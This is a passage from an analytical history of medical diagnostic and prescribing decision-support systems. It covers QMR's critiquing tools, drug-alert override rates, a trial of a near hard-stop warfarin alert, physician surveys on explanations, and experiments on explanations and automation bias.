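Randolph Miller and Myers kept the knowledge base and changed what physicians could do with it. A full INTERNIST-I consultation required an account on a research computer at Stanford and took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes, including the time needed to translate the case into the program's terms. More fundamentally, the group realised that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when they meet a difficult case. Yet with INTERNIST-I, they had supplied the facts, answered the program's questions and waited for the diagnosis, as if they had no such ability.

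Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, reject this arrangement. The model's name compares the program to an oracle such as the one at Delphi, which people consulted for a pronouncement. They believed that early developers, themselves included, had adopted an overambitious model of diagnostic support, and that this had helped limit the acceptance of such programs.

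Their replacement was Quick Medical Reference, or QMR, which ran on a personal computer and answered in seconds or minutes. It was a set of tools that a physician could use in any order:

- *Looking something up.* QMR could display the commonest findings in a disease, the findings that best confirmed it, or other diseases that resembled it.
- *Finding a disease to fit a few findings.* For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low proportion of red blood cells, it produced 135 ranked possibilities, headed by a bacterial infection of the heart.
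- *Critiquing a diagnosis.* The physician named a disease, and QMR listed the patient's findings that it explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the findings still worth checking.
- *Screening for complications.* For diabetes, it listed findings that would help detect damage to the eyes, the kidneys or the heart's arteries.

Physicians could still have a full consultation, or they could use only as much of the knowledge base as they needed and do the rest of the reasoning themselves.

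QMR's critiquing tool assessed a physician's diagnosis much as ATTENDING assessed an anaesthetic plan. At Stanford, Greg Cooper built a similar program, NESTOR, which *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes as critiquing diagnoses of disorders of calcium metabolism. QMR's lists also served as a simple explanation. Physicians could see which findings counted for and against their diagnosis and decide whether, say, a missing fever was a reason to doubt it.

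The lists were better documented than most rule-based programs. Myers had insisted that a finding could enter a profile only if two separate groups had reliably reported it. After 1988, contributors used an editing program that recorded the published sources for each entry, how authoritative they were, and how many patients had shown the finding, for example 15 out of 31. Unlike the justifications Swartout had put into XPLAIN, these records gave maintainers evidence that a finding and a disease occur together but did not explain why. The evoking strengths had a weaker basis, since they came mainly from the judgment of Myers and other senior clinicians.

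Having a choice of tools meant that physicians had to learn what each tool did. The group gave QMR away to physicians who attended a course of three half-days at meetings of the American College of Physicians. Miller remembers that they arrived expecting functions that QMR did not have and had never imagined some of those it did. Even highly capable clinicians needed more than a one-hour lecture with a demonstration. They had to work on their own problems with an experienced user beside them.

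A company that Masarie founded in 1990 began to sell QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation soon bought it. Miller hypothesizes that sales eventually faltered because buyers did not get this kind of training. He may be right, but *Diagnostic Support* (1999), a commentary on the INTERNIST-I paper, observes that no large diagnostic expert system had come into widespread use in internal medicine. Giving physicians control removed one obstacle to these programs, but it did not make QMR a lasting commercial success.

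### What the physician has to bring

Apart from its effect on physicians' pride, critiquing helps a program explain its advice. A program that recommends a treatment cannot predict which part of the recommendation will surprise the physician, so it must explain everything or wait for questions. A program that starts from the physician's plan can explain only the points where its recommendation differs. The physician has already thought about the case and is better able to judge those points.

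But physicians who are completely stuck, as many of MYCIN's intended users might have been, can only give a pure critiquing program a guess, and will get back a long list of faults. QMR handled this better because a physician without a hypothesis could start with the findings.

A subtler danger is that the physician's first idea will determine what the program examines. ATTENDING depended on the anaesthetist's list of the patient's problems. If the list omitted heart disease, the program could critique the choice of drugs sensibly and still miss the most important risk. Its comments on the anaesthetic also wouldn't help much if the real mistake was to operate that evening instead of the next morning.

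QMR's critiquing tool had a similar weakness. For every disease, INTERNIST-I had kept a fourth list, of the patient's findings that the disease did not explain. These findings are often the best sign that a diagnosis is wrong or that the patient has a second disease. Miller does not include this list among those QMR produced when it critiqued a diagnosis. A physician who suspected a heart infection could therefore have seen several findings in its favour and felt reassured. The other 134 possibilities were in a separate tool, which the physician would have opened only after doubting the diagnosis.

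Critiquing programs can also annoy physicians with comments that are correct but trivial. This is hard to avoid in a program that works from records, because some of its comments will be about things the physician has already rejected for a reason not in the record. If the program asked for the reason, it would soon be demanding justification in the way ONCOCIN's users had resented.

Published treatment guidelines make part of this easier because they give the program a standard to cite. The program can use them to identify an unusual prescription, but not to determine whether the physician had a good reason for it. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (2010) describes ASTI 3, a program that compares prescriptions with five guidelines on cardiovascular risk. When a treatment is not recommended, the program explains in writing why the physician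 should not prescribe it. Its developers were then planning a randomised trial to find out whether this changed medical practice or helped patients.

With ATTENDING and QMR, physicians at least chose when to ask for criticism. A program that reads records or prescriptions directly can comment without being asked, as drug alerts do. This saves physicians the work of describing the case, but they can no longer choose whether to get a second opinion on it.

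## Drug and order alerts: what happened when overriding became routine

HyperCritic could comment on a prescription unprompted because the patient's record was already in the computer. Some hospitals had been checking drug orders in much the same way since the 1970s.

An early example was HELP (Health Evaluation through Logical Processing), at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. Gardner, Pryor and Warner (1999), in *The HELP hospital information system*, trace it to 1967, when it served a heart catheterization laboratory and an intensive care unit for patients recovering from open-heart surgery. It grew into a hospital-wide system with laboratory results, diagnoses, allergies and drug orders in one database. The computer could therefore use forward chaining whenever a new fact arrived, without waiting for a physician to start a consultation.

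HELP's developers argued for checking orders automatically because few orders involve a dangerous drug. Physicians who had to request each check would nearly always find nothing wrong, so the effort would rarely seem worthwhile. A physician who has overlooked a problem also has no particular reason to request a check.

At first, drug alerts reached the prescriber through a pharmacist. Physicians wrote their orders by hand, and a pharmacist or nurse entered them into HELP, which checked them against the patient's other drugs, laboratory results and allergies. Hulse, Clark and colleagues report in *Computerized Medication Monitoring System* that warnings went to the pharmacist, who explained the problem to the physician or nursing staff. About 5% of 13,727 patients had drug alerts. The pharmacist could answer questions and, presumably, drop a warning that made no sense for that patient.

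This changed when physicians began to enter orders themselves, because software could then show them warnings directly on screen. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar change at an Indianapolis hospital that used the Regenstrief Medical Record System. In the 1970s, the system applied its rules each evening to the records of the next day's patients and printed reminders, which staff attached to the front of the charts. In the 1980s, clinicians began to get prompts directly from a program that also let them enter orders.

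### From order to override

The Arden Syntax is a standard format for writing medical rules so that hospitals can share them. It is based largely on the HELP and Regenstrief systems (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993, *The arden syntax for medical logic modules*). Each rule goes into a Medical Logic Module, which holds enough knowledge to make a single decision. HL7, which publishes the standard, describes three groups of slots in its guide *Arden Syntax*. The first is for maintenance details, such as the author, version and date. The second, the library, holds the module's purpose, an explanation and any references. The third contains what the computer runs, including the data it needs, the logic and the action to take. In December 2023, HL7 issued a trial version that supports FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health records (HL7, 2023).

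A simple module might deal with warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. It would work roughly as follows:

1. *Trigger.* A physician orders the antibiotic, and the order starts the module.
2. *Data.* The module retrieves the patient's current drugs from the hospital database.
3. *Logic.* If the list includes warfarin, the module concludes that an alert is due.
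4. *Message.* A box appears on the screen, naming the two drugs and the risk of bleeding.
5. *Override.* The physician decides to go ahead and, if the system requires a reason, picks one from a list, such as "Will monitor".
6. *Record.* The system stores the alert, the response and the reason.

This alert is easier to follow than most of MYCIN's conclusions. It depends on a single rule, so the physician doesn't need a HOW command to trace it, and the message can include both facts behind it. The message can also include the danger, which MYCIN's rules often left out.

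But the physician can't question the alert. Someone who wants to know how large the risk is, or whether a lower dose of warfarin would make the combination safe, has to look elsewhere. If the module holds a medical reason, it is in the explanation slot. HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.10 draft* (2014) requires that slot but makes citations optional. The slot holds prewritten text, which can stop matching the module's logic, as Swartout had warned. The message comes from the action slot, so a module could contain a good explanation that the prescriber never sees.

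This kind of alert is also a crude form of critiquing, because the rule checks only whether two drugs are combined, not how the physician plans to manage the risk. A physician who has arranged extra clotting tests gets the same warning as one who has forgotten that the patient takes warfarin.

### How often clinicians override

In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety alerts and found that physicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. The review, later a chapter of van der Sijs's doctoral thesis (2009), concluded that overriding may often be justified. It attributed much of the overriding to the alerting systems, which interrupted physicians, presented information unclearly and produced too many warnings that did not apply. It also distinguished appropriate alerts from useful ones, because an alert can be right about an interaction but useless to a physician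 who has already taken that interaction into account.

Override rates have not fallen since. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The paper is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

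Two studies from 2026 report even higher rates. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* uses Canadian hospital records and reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group, so the figure doesn't reflect physicians alone. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports an override rate of 98.9% for 101,492 allergy alerts. Those alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of about 11 each.

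Clinicians accept some alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about a common group of painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 912 of the 949 alerts (96%) for patients who had not taken such a drug before, but only 40% of those for patients who had.

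An earlier study, *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, found the same pattern with interaction alerts. The odds of a clinician accepting an alert were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. This could be good judgment, since a patient's safe use of a drug is some evidence against the warning. Clinicians could also be overriding the alert out of habit, even though the risk may have grown since the last prescription because the patient is older or has started another drug.

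### Bad alerts or careless users?

A high override rate can mean that most alerts are unnecessary or that clinicians are dismissing important warnings. Suppose two hospitals each produce 100 alerts, and clinicians at each override 90. At the first hospital, only 10 alerts point to a real danger, and clinicians accept exactly those. At the second, 50 alerts point to a real danger, and clinicians accept 10 of those and override the other 40. Both hospitals report an override rate of 90%, although only the second hospital's overrides could injure patients.

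To tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, someone has to review the patients' records. Few researchers have done this, and their results vary widely. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. An average of these figures would not help a hospital decide what to do about its own alerts. Only five of the 44 studies looked at clinical outcomes.

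Overriding an alert is sometimes sensible because the alert itself is at fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt for physicians to check a newly admitted patient's home medications. Pharmacists are supposed to do their part of the check first, and the prompt appears if a physician opens the process too early. Another alert, meant for hospital admissions, appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the patient's record.

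Inappropriate overrides are usually attributed to alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop paying enough attention to any of them. Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* quotes the researcher Melissa Baysari, who suspects that overriding becomes a habit that lets clinicians get through their work quickly. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* describes a case that fits this explanation. Staff treating a two-year-old boy overrode more than 100 drug allergy alerts to give him alternative medicines. When a new allergy alert appeared, they had become so used to overriding that he kept receiving an unsuitable drug. His condition worsened, partly because of the confusion, and he later died.

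Researchers have found alert fatigue hard to measure. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues explain why the override rate is a poor measure of whether clinicians still read alerts. If clinicians had stopped reading them, they would be expected to override all kinds at similar rates, but the rates differed a good deal in one study Ray and colleagues cite. Interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides, though not the most overrides in total. Clinicians may have been reading those alerts and underestimating the danger. In that case, showing the severity more clearly would help more than reducing the number of alerts.

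By this test, the overrides of the 2023 allergy alerts look more like fatigue. Clinicians overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often as the rest (98.5% versus 98.9%). But the rates could also be this close if many of the allergy records were wrong or out of date. Nausea, which is usually a side effect rather than an allergy, was among the most common recorded reactions.

The number of alerts doesn't always have much effect on the override rate, either. Physicians using a commercial system that its owners had worked hard to improve saw an average of only 1.3 interaction alerts a day, but they still overrode alerts as often as physicians had a decade earlier. Those who saw more alerts were not significantly more likely to override them.

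Ray and colleagues propose that researchers instead look for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This measure is more convincing, but nobody has validated it, and someone would have to keep judging which responses were appropriate.

### A trial of a nearly hard stop

A hospital can make it harder for clinicians to click past warnings. A hard stop blocks the order, and the prescriber cannot override it at the screen. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to a hard stop for warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in a randomised trial published in 2010. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how it worked.

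Under an existing policy, pharmacists at the university's hospital telephoned prescribers of this combination to warn about the risk of bleeding, but some clinicians still prescribed the two drugs together. The new alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering the antibiotic were to contact the pharmacy if they thought the need was urgent, and those ordering warfarin were to stop the antibiotic first. Clinicians could override the alert on the screen only by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, which they did for only seven alerts.

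The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all resident physicians, to the new alert or to the existing telephone calls. For the second group, the computer recorded when an alert would have appeared but did not display it. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
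| Clinicians with at least one alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The share of alerts after which clinicians reordered the drug fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar say that clinicians who saw the alert were 88% less likely to reorder the drug, but that figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.12 and overstates the change. The proportion of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

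The alert changed prescribing without giving much of a reason, which shows that a program can get clinicians to comply without helping them to judge its advice. Its text mentioned a significant interaction but not bleeding, whereas the pharmacists explained the risk. Explanations may still help, because the alert had other advantages over the pharmacists. It appeared at once and blocked the order, and the ten-minute limit may have favoured it in the comparison, since a pharmacist might not have called by then.

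The researchers also looked for harm each month and found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had gone wrong. One got the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get it when it was needed to prevent an infection. The other two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused.

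The university's Institutional Review Board, which oversees research ethics, nevertheless ended the trial after about six of its planned seven months. Before the trial, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned the ethics of withholding the alert from half of the clinicians.

Nobody knows whether the alert did more good than harm. Four cases among 52 patients is worrying, but the researchers did not count the bleeds the alert prevented. Strom and Schinnar note that counting them would have required a further review of the patients who went on to receive both drugs. The message may have contributed to the warfarin delays, because when the new order was for warfarin, its instructions had no option for a patient who urgently needed both drugs.

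### Making clinicians give a reason

A milder approach is to let clinicians go ahead once they give a reason, as ONCOCIN did at one stage. The best-known evidence for it comes from Roshanov and colleagues, who analysed 162 randomised trials of decision support systems. They found that 94 of the systems were effective, meaning that they significantly improved clinicians' care or patients' health, usually judged by the trial's main outcome.

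Systems that required a reason for overriding advice had 11.23 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72). For a system that would otherwise have an even chance of success, this corresponds to a chance of about 92%, with an interval from about 66% to 98%. The data therefore support some advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

It's also unclear whether requiring reasons produced the success. Each trial randomised patients, clinicians or clinics to have a system or not, but none randomised whether the system required reasons. Teams that required them may have been more careful in other ways, such as by limiting their advice to important matters, or had firmer support from their hospital's managers. Roshanov and colleagues stress that their analysis is observational and that they had no data on leadership, training or how easy each system was to use. Their definition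 of success also ignored the size of an improvement, so a trivial one could count.

But Roshanov and colleagues also found that systems that gave advice inside an electronic record or ordering program had lower odds of success than other systems (odds ratio 0.37, 0.17 to 0.80). They suggest that a prompt is less effective when it appears beside many others. If so, a requirement to give reasons might work in a trial of one well-chosen prompt but fail in a hospital that applies it to every alert. Only 21% of the systems in the trials were commercial products, while nearly all the systems that clinicians will use are commercial.

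### What the extra step is worth

The argument for this kind of friction is that many warnings have almost no effect without it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert and 54.2% of those that triggered a warning, but only 0.99% of those that triggered a reminder. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so friction may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 52,146 reminders led to only 517 interceptions, which is very little benefit for so many interruptions.

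Having to give a reason for overriding an alert may also make a physician stop and think, and perhaps notice that they don't have a good one. The recorded reason could also help a pharmacist check the order or help maintainers find bad rules.

Override records are often of little use. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a US government agency's summary, describes a study at six Veterans Affairs medical centres. More than 70% of the overrides involved critical interactions, yet 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. The reasons they did enter rarely helped the pharmacists verifying the orders.

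For the allergy alerts from 2023, the most common reason for overriding, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although an allergy is not a drug interaction. The next most common was "Chart Review: No Action". Clinicians may have chosen whatever let them continue, or the list may not have included a better option. Either way, a reviewer reading these entries could not tell a careful decision from a careless one. "Will monitor", a common reason in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, is more plausible, but the entry doesn't show whether anyone then monitored the patient.

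When the Canadian researchers compared 65 overridden alerts in their data with the patients' charts, only 88% matched, because some alerts were missing from the charts.

Dismissing alerts also takes time. If staff needed five seconds to dismiss each of the 850,672 alerts in the Canadian data, they would have spent about 1,180 hours on them in a year. At 20 seconds each, which would allow for typing a reason, the total would be about 4,700 hours.

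A more serious objection, raised by Roshanov and colleagues, is that requiring reasons becomes dangerous when clinicians accept a recommendation just to avoid explaining themselves. This leads to the same result as automation bias, the tendency to follow a program's advice when it is wrong, but for a different reason. The override rate would fall, so this would look like a success in the statistics.

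On this evidence, requiring physicians to give a reason for an override makes most sense for a few alerts about serious dangers, where exceptions are rare and somebody will read the reason. A hard stop needs even more care because its designers have to anticipate the legitimate exceptions, and the Pennsylvania alert allowed for only one on the screen. Most hospitals would have to remove many alerts first. Roshanov and colleagues cite one group's estimate that agreeing on priorities could eliminate at most a third of the interaction alerts that interrupt prescribers.

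## What physicians said they wanted, and what experiments found

When a hospital requires a reason for an override, the physician has to explain. MYCIN's builders had wanted the program to explain its advice, because they were convinced that physicians would not accept it otherwise. In 1980 they asked physicians what they wanted.

Stanford held a tutorial on artificial intelligence in medicine that August. Randy Teach, a doctoral student in educational psychology who had joined the group that summer, worked with Shortliffe on a questionnaire for everyone who had registered. It was returned by 85 physicians, 90% of those on the list (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981, *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*). Because people who sign up for such a course may be unusually keen on computers, Teach and Shortliffe also wrote to 149 physicians picked at random from Stanford's clinical faculty and its affiliates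 in the community, none of whom chose to attend the tutorial. Of these, 61 (41%) returned the questionnaire.

Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians, 46% of whom had no experience with computers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the 1984 book that reprints the survey, gives the number of physicians as 200. The smaller figure is more reliable because Teach and Shortliffe show how they arrived at it.

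One part of Teach and Shortliffe's questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of a consultation program. Physicians rated each one from "strongly disagree" (scored as -2) to "strongly agree" (+2).

| A consultation program should… | Mean rating |
|---|---:|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible enough to use at any time and place | 1.14 |
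| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and treatments | 0.85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| show common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| respond to voice commands instead of typing | 0.26 |
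| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 |
| significantly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | -0.08 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | -0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | -0.80 |

The physicians rated explanation highest by a clear margin, and their ratings of it varied less than those of any other item on the list. Academics and private practitioners gave similar answers, as did those with and without computer experience.

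The other parts of the questionnaire covered which uses of computers physicians would accept and what effects they expected. On average they accepted 5.5 of eight applications, and they preferred programs that helped with clinical work to those that took over their tasks. Surgeons accepted fewer (4.4) than physicians in medical specialties (6.0). Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting more government control, higher costs, and patients who blamed the computer for bad treatment. They did not expect to lose time or to need fewer specialists.

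Half of the people who took the tutorial, a two-day session with the developers of these programs, filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, apparently because of the tutorial, but the order of the demands had not changed.

### How far the ratings go

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians "will reject a system that dogmatically offers advice", however accurate it is. The physicians they surveyed said that a program should explain itself, but Teach and Shortliffe never asked them whether they would use an accurate program that gave no reasons.

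The physicians were also not asked to choose between explanation and accuracy. Explanation is at the top of the table and "never make an incorrect diagnosis" is near the bottom, but that item is about perfection. A physician could think perfection unreasonable to demand and still prefer a program that was right 95% of the time without explanations to one that was right 80% of the time with them.

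The list also left out the power to override or change the advice, which the Stanford group had treated as the physician's right from the start. Perhaps the physicians took it for granted. They opposed making a program the standard of practice, which suggests that they wanted to be free to depart from its advice, but they were answering a different question.

What people say they want from an imagined program may also be a poor guide to what they will do with a real one. The physicians ranked "little effort to learn or use" only ninth. Yet the extra effort was one of the main reasons the group expected physicians not to use MYCIN, and ONCOCIN became more popular once it saved physicians from having to dictate notes. Effort may matter much more to physicians when patients are waiting than when they are filling in a questionnaire.

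Teach and Shortliffe write in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty from the 146 physicians to the country's physicians, since nearly all the tutorial participants were academics or had academic affiliations and the comparison group came from a similar population. In their recommendations, however, they see "no reason to assume" that a national survey would give markedly different results. The footnote's caution is the safer position, especially as 59% of the physicians outside the tutorial did not reply.

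The survey is still decent evidence that physicians around Stanford in 1980 liked the idea of explanations. Until then, the only evidence for this had been the designers' own impressions. The survey could not show whether explanations changed what physicians did.

### Liking, trusting, following, and following only when it is right

In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey of the Stanford group list seven things that the developers of a medical program should demonstrate in turn: that physicians need it, that it performs like an expert, that physicians can use it easily, that they return to it when they don't have to, that it affects how they manage patients, that patients benefit, and that it is worth the cost. They knew of no program that had met all seven criteria, and most had been tested only on whether they performed like an expert.

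To assess a program's effect on patient management, Shortliffe and Clancey ask whether physicians follow its advice. Some of that advice will be wrong, so it also matters whether the advice they follow is correct.

A physician may *like* a program because its answers are clear or it is pleasant to use. *Trusting* the program means believing that its advice is probably right. *Following* it means acting on the advice, which people sometimes do without much trust, such as when an alert blocks the order. *Well-placed reliance* means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

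Physicians can accept more of a program's recommendations without judging them more accurately. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and physicians who see no explanations follow 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. They accept 80 recommendations and judge 80 correctly (the 70 right ones they followed and the 10 wrong ones they rejected). If explanations persuade them to follow 78 right recommendations and 18 wrong ones, acceptance rises to 96, but they still judge only 80 correctly. If a different explanation leads them to follow 72 right recommendations and 3 wrong ones, acceptance falls to 75, but they judge 89 correctly.

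An experiment that measured only acceptance would favour the first explanation. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to include some wrong advice.

### Twenty auditors

Fifteen years after the survey, Ye and Johnson (1995) wrote in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* that there was still little empirical evidence that explanations influenced users' confidence in an expert system or their acceptance of its advice. To test for this influence, they had 20 practising auditors evaluate an expert system's conclusions in a laboratory.

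An experiment with auditors used a theoretical model of argument to compare traces, justifications and explanations of strategy, much the same kinds of explanation that Clancey and Swartout had worked on. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes toward the system most.

This supports the complaint that a printed rule is not enough. MYCIN's WHY command gave a trace, whereas the auditors responded best to the kind of answer XPLAIN was built to provide. But the experiment was small, and it measured how the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions changed. It is therefore evidence about trust and acceptance, not about whether the auditors could spot a bad conclusion.

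Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields where decisions rest on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Some medical decisions fit this description well, such as choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. The physician must use judgment to make a serious decision, and may never find out whether another drug would have worked better. Other decisions fit less well because a later test shows whether the diagnosis was right.

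The same conditions also make persuasion risky. If nobody can readily check the conclusion, a plausible justification for a wrong one may be just as convincing as a sound justification.

The auditors were also experienced in their own field. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) report in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that earlier research had shown that expertise affects which explanations people choose and why they look for them. MYCIN's intended users were physicians working outside their specialty, so what persuaded practising auditors may not be what those physicians would have needed. Arnold and colleagues add that the use of simulated systems had limited earlier studies.

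### Explanations in the operating room

The closest medical counterpart used a probabilistic program, ALARM, instead of rules. ALARM helped anaesthetists interpret the monitors during surgery. It was a belief network, a diagram of variables joined by probabilities, the kind of method Heckerman and Shortliffe had recommended in place of certainty factors. A second program, INSITE, explained ALARM's conclusions by showing which findings supported or contradicted a diagnosis, which findings mattered most, and how each one affected the result. Builders of rule-based programs had often claimed that probabilistic systems could hardly explain their conclusions.

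Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, gave six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students ten written cases, each with a short history and nine monitor readings. The participants wrote their possible diagnoses and what they would do next, then consulted the computer and answered the same questions again. For half of the cases, each participant saw only ALARM's conclusions, and for the other half they could also ask INSITE for explanations. The researchers matched the cases by difficulty and the participants by experience before assigning them at random. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program judged which diagnoses were correct.

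| Change or rating after using the computer | ALARM alone | ALARM with explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assessments | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a smaller share of the list | 13 | 16 |
| Wrong diagnoses became a larger share of the list | 6 | 0 |
| Participant added at least one new wrong diagnosis | 7 | 1 |
| Planned actions showed more confidence | 19 | 31 |
| Planned actions showed less confidence | 10 | 4 |
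| Participant rated the presentation better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |
| Participant thought ALARM's model did not capture the case | 14 | 24 |

People given explanations added fewer wrong diagnoses, which was the main benefit. They did not find the advice more helpful than people without explanations did, and they rated it above "somewhat helpful" slightly less often (31 assessments against 35), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

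The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values imply. For the two rows about added errors, those values are 0.01 and 0.03, which match a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.03 and 0.06. The tests also treat 130 assessments as independent, although they came from only 13 people.

A more basic limitation is that Suermondt and Cooper chose only cases in which ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first. They did this to avoid misleading anyone, and they acknowledge that better performance in this study therefore meant closer agreement with the computer. An explanation that made people believe anything ALARM concluded would have done very well. Participants' extra confidence was also welcome because the advice was good.

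The last row of the table suggests that the explanations did more than persuade. People who saw them criticised ALARM's model more often, although the model was the same in both conditions. Suermondt and Cooper thought the explanations had shown users how many possibilities the network left out. That would be useful, because it would give users a reason to be careful on the next case. However, the result they call significant has a p-value of 0.10, which does not meet the usual standard.

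They end by asking how explanations would affect users if the computer's conclusions were misleading. The experiment could not show whether explanations would give users false confidence or help them eliminate the bad advice.

### A critiquing program in the blood bank

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested a critiquing expert system with medical technologists, the laboratory staff who identify antibodies in a patient's blood that can cause a dangerous reaction to a transfusion. One group worked through four cases with the program's criticism, and the other had no decision support. The group with the program had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005) and showed a trend toward better performance even where the program's knowledge was inadequate.

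That last result is encouraging for the kind of critiquing that Langlotz and Perry Miller had favoured. A technologist who does the work and gets comments on it is still thinking about the case when the program has nothing useful to add. But the study compared AIDA with no program at all. AIDA's criticisms may have helped by explaining something, catching a slip, or making people follow a careful procedure, and this design cannot separate these effects.

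### Automation bias

Physicians who rely too much on a program may act on its bad advice (a commission error) or miss a problem because the program did not flag it (an omission error). Both are forms of automation bias. As defined in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), this bias results from people using the automated cue as a substitute for seeking out and thinking about the information themselves.

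In one experiment, 120 students in the last two years of medical school used a simulated prescribing system. Each student worked through nine cases, entering a list of medicines for each patient. Every list contained one medicine that was clearly dangerous for that patient, and the rest were safe. The students had no alerts for three of the cases, and for another three they had correct alerts, which flagged only the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, the program flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one.

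| Share of cases in which the student… | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped greatly, since students working alone missed about half of the dangerous medicines. With wrong alerts, students did much worse than they had alone. If they had behaved the same way at other levels of accuracy, alerts would have reduced the total number of dangerous prescriptions as long as they caught more than about 41% of them. False alerts also led students to leave out safe medicines, with no comparable gain to offset this.

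The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check a standard drug reference built into the system. Each alert described the supposed problem in general and then in detail, and linked to the reference's entry for that medicine. Most students accepted the false alert even though they could have disproved it by checking that entry.

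This does not prove that the description in the alert was useless, because no group saw alerts without it. Leaving out a medicine may also have seemed the safe choice, especially when no real patient would go untreated. The participants were students with an average age of 24, and most rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a literature review, reports a common concern that people will rely on programs most under time pressure or a heavy workload. Lyell and colleagues interrupted some cases with a dose calculation and made others longer and more complicated, but neither change significantly affected automation bias. They did not test time pressure.

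Their findings seem to conflict with what happens in hospitals where clinicians override most alerts. The difference is probably due to the circumstances. The students saw about one alert per case in a system they had just been told was accurate, whereas hospital staff may have dismissed thousands of irrelevant ones. The same physician could override alerts out of habit and, later that day, miss a dangerous order because no alert appeared.

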